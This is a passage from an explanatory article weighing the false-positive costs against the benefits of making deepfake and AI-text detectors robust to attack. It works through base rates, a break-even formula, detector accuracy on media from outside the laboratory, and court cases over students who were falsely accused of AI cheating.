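A person's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each submission. If a detector's errors were independent, a student who handed in 30 honest essays would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a 60% chance at 3%. In practice, the detector probably flags the same people repeatedly because of their style or equipment.

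AUC doesn't reflect the base rate. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) imagine a defence against impersonation on calls that interrupts 90% of attacks and 1% of genuine conversations. If 1% of conversations are attacks, 48% of the conversations it interrupts are attacks. That share falls to 8% at a base rate of 0.1% and to 0.9% at a base rate of 0.01%, although the AUC stays the same.

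The share of images that are fake can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single image detector with an ensemble whose false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images were fake, 57% of the single detector's flags would be right, but only 13% of the ensemble's.

### The break-even point

The million-file example so far has no attackers, so the defence can only do harm. Now suppose that attackers have altered every fake and the defence raises detection of these fakes from 30% to 80%. The 30% figure is realistic for a strong attack, since *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) cites research in which attacks often pushed detection below 70% at a low false-positive rate, and in some cases below 30%.

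The defence now catches 5,000 more fakes. It still causes 19,800 extra false flags, about four for each extra fake caught. The share of flags that are correct falls slightly, from 23% to 21%.

Usually, attackers will have altered only some of the fakes. Let a be that share, G the rise in detection of altered fakes, L the fall in detection of unaltered ones, and R the rise in the false-positive rate. If a missed fake costs M and a false flag costs W, the defence is worth having when

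π · [aG − (1 − a)L] · M > (1 − π) · R · W.

The left side is the harm the defence prevents per upload, and the right side is the harm it causes. The table uses the example's numbers (G = 0.50, L = 0.02 and R = 0.02) to show how many times more harmful a missed fake must be than a false flag for the defence to prevent as much harm as it causes.

| Share of uploads that are fake | 10% of fakes attacked | 50% attacked | 100% attacked |
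|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 624 | 83 | 40 |
| 1% | 62 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

If attackers alter fewer than about 4% of the fakes, the defence catches fewer fakes overall and isn't worth having at any cost ratio.

This calculation favours the defence because it compares the detectors at different false-positive rates. If the operator lowered the undefended detector's threshold until it also flagged 3% of authentic files, that detector would probably catch more than 30% of the altered fakes. A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false-positive rate and count the altered fakes each one catches.

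The calculation may also undervalue the defence, because the share of altered fakes isn't fixed. More people will attack a detector that misses 70% of altered fakes than one that misses 20%. An operator who sees few attacks today could see many more once an attack method becomes widely known.

### When a defence is worth having

A robust detector makes most sense where fakes are common. A fact-checking desk mostly receives files that someone already suspects, so the share of fakes among them may be closer to 50% than to 1%. If half of those fakes were altered, the defence in the example would be worthwhile even if a false flag did ten times as much harm as a missed fake.

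It also makes sense where a false flag does little harm. Ho and colleagues note that more false alarms may be justified when a flag prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Restricting checks to large transfers can also raise the base rate of fakes among the calls checked. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*, a May 2026 report on what appears to be an earlier version of their paper, says automated detectors played no part in exposing three well-known impersonation attempts. In one, a Ferrari executive stopped the caller by asking a personal question that only the real chief executive could answer.

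Human review can also reduce the harm a false flag does. In the example where attackers altered every fake, the defence raises the number of flags from 12,900 to 37,700. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the extra work takes about 830 hours, or ten minutes per extra fake caught. Many platforms might accept that, provided the reviewers are good at telling fakes from authentic media.

Reviewers who judge only by appearance often make mistakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May – For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit community that votes on whether posts are AI-generated. The community missed 24 AI posts and wrongly judged 55 authentic posts to be AI. The paper's published rates imply that those 55 were about a third of the authentic posts. If reviewers with the same error rates checked the 37,700 flags, they would correctly confirm about 6,400 fakes and wrongly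 confirm about 9,800 authentic files as fake. This assumes the flagged files are no harder to judge than the Reddit posts.

People may do better when they can look for a file's origin. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), trained labellers searched for original sources and consulted fact-checkers' articles, which takes much longer than two minutes. When the team leader rechecked a sample, the leader's label differed from the labeller's for 7% to 9% of items, and most of these disagreements were about whether the item's status could be known.

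An operator can also require two detectors to agree. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tried this with three detectors on 2,000 generated and 2,000 other images, and the number of false flags per correct flag fell from 0.22 to 0.02. If only 1% of images were fake, those ratios would be 99 times as high, or about 22 and 2, so most flags would be wrong even with the agreement rule. The paper didn't test whether a single detector with a stricter threshold would do as well.

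Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging an item helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two text detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when practically every flag would be false. The detectors agreed on 5,278 flags, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. They tended to detect the same AI-generated texts, so requiring agreement would remove many more false flags than correct ones. But the rule is weak against attackers, who need to fool only one detector to avoid a flag.

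### How the cost compares with failures in the field

The defences described earlier that left image detectors usable typically lowered AUC on clean images by 0.01 to 0.07. Detectors often lose far more than that on media from outside the laboratory.

Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. On this collection, the AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images, and none exceeded 0.58. People often submitted files because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so the collection is harder to classify than ordinary uploads.

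*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on videos of people speaking in public, made with seven generators released in 2025 and 2026. Their AUC was 0.18 to 0.45 lower than on a recent benchmark of manipulated faces, and the best detector reached only 0.70. All nine had been trained on the manipulated faces in FaceForensics++, whereas these videos were entirely synthetic, so the drop reflects a different kind of fake as well as better generators. Viewers watching without sound correctly identified 53% of the fakes and 76% of the authentic videos.

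What happens to a file after it is generated can affect detection as much as which model generated it. Jia and colleagues report results for re-digitised images, meaning images captured again from a copy. DIRE, a detector that uses reconstruction error, had an overall accuracy of 79.4% on this benchmark but detected only 1.4% of the re-digitised fakes.

Commercial tools tend to do better, but even a highly accurate tool can flag many authentic items as fake. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested several commercial tools in September 2025 on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

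| Tool and media | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Authentic items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender, images | 93.5% | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not, images | 89.2% | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| Hive Moderation, images | 83.6% | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| AI or Not, video | 75.1% | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |
| Hive Moderation, video | 44.5% | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |

More than 80% of the items were fake, so mistakes on authentic media had little effect on accuracy. AI or Not flagged most of the authentic videos as fake and still scored 75%. A program that labelled every video fake would have scored 81.5%, more than any of the three commercial video tools tested. With only 32 authentic items of each kind, the false-positive rates from these results are very rough estimates.

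Developers can recover some of the loss on new media. On the images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, three open-source detectors were only 61% to 69% accurate after fine-tuning. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung raised the accuracy of one of these methods to 81% just by choosing better training settings (*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, 2025).

The accuracy lost to a defence matters even when detectors already lose accuracy in the field, because the two losses can affect different people. If an operator keeps an old threshold, the errors from new generators are mostly missed fakes. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) found average detection accuracies of only 18% to 30% on images from three recent generators. If the operator lowers the threshold to catch more fakes, the detector also flags more authentic media. When von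 Stryk and Keuper reset thresholds on modern fakes, several detectors that had flagged at most 11% of phone photographs flagged between 17% and 91%. Only 0.03% of the photographs in their full collection came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the rates could differ for current phones, which process images more heavily.

Poor detection in the field also makes a defence harder to justify. If the defence in the example raised detection of altered fakes from 15% to 40%, instead of from 30% to 80%, it would add about eight false flags for each extra fake caught, instead of four.

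What the operator counts as a flag can affect the false-positive rate more than the defence does. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial text detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Also counting "mixed" labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold, compared with the threefold increase from the defence in the example.

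### What false flags have done to people

The best-documented harm is in education. In a poll cited in The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?*, 43% of US teachers of grades six to twelve said they had used AI detectors in the 2024/25 school year. The article describes Marley Stevens, a student in Georgia whose paper was flagged in 2023 after she used Grammarly, a writing assistant her university recommended. She received a zero, went through a six-month misconduct and appeals process, and lost her scholarship.

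Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, took a similar dispute to court. In November 2024, the detector Turnitin gave his essay an AI score of 100%. Newby said he had written it with help from a tutor in the university's programme for autistic students, and submitted results from two other detectors that classified it as human-written. Adelphi found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

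Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding against Orion Newby and ordered the university to clear his record. The judge held that an email from the professor had undermined the accusation, that the university had ignored Newby's evidence, and that the official who decided the case had also decided the appeal. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he did not use AI, but the ruling contains no such finding. It also doesn't assess Turnitin's accuracy, which Adelphi had defended in its court papers, according to Newsday.

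Few students could afford a case like this. Newby's family spent more than $100,000 on it, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish article based on reporting by The Times. The original penalty was only a workshop, but CBS News reports that his parents hired a lawyer because a second alleged offence could have led to expulsion.

Removing detectors wouldn't end such disputes. The Independent's *Michigan student accused of AI-generating papers sues for disability discrimination* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which a student alleges that instructors accused her based on her writing style and on comparisons with AI output made from her own outlines. She alleges that they mistook traits related to her disability for signs of AI use. The article doesn't mention any detector flagging her work.

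These accounts show how much harm a false flag can do when an institution treats it as strong evidence, and therefore how large W can be in the break-even formula. None of them suggests that a defence against attacks caused the accusation.

### What a testable requirement would contain

The Newby ruling set no maximum error rate for detectors because it was about whether the university had acted rationally and followed its own rules. Ho and colleagues want standards bodies and buyers to look beyond headline scores. They propose that anyone making a claim such as "99% accurate deepfake detection" should state the generators, channel conditions, threshold setting and base rate behind it. Their proposal doesn't establish what existing laws or standards require.

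Testing whether a detector meets a limit on false positives requires enough authentic media. If a detector flags none of 300 randomly chosen authentic files, the tester can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 files with no false flags. With 32 files, as in Lin and colleagues' test, even a perfect result would be consistent with a rate of almost 9%. The files should also resemble what the detector will process, including compressed copies and photographs from current phones.

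A robustness requirement would also need to specify the attacker's perturbation budget, number of queries and available surrogates. The robustness test should use the same detection threshold as the false-positive test. If developers could choose a separate threshold for each test, a detector could pass both even if no single threshold met both limits.
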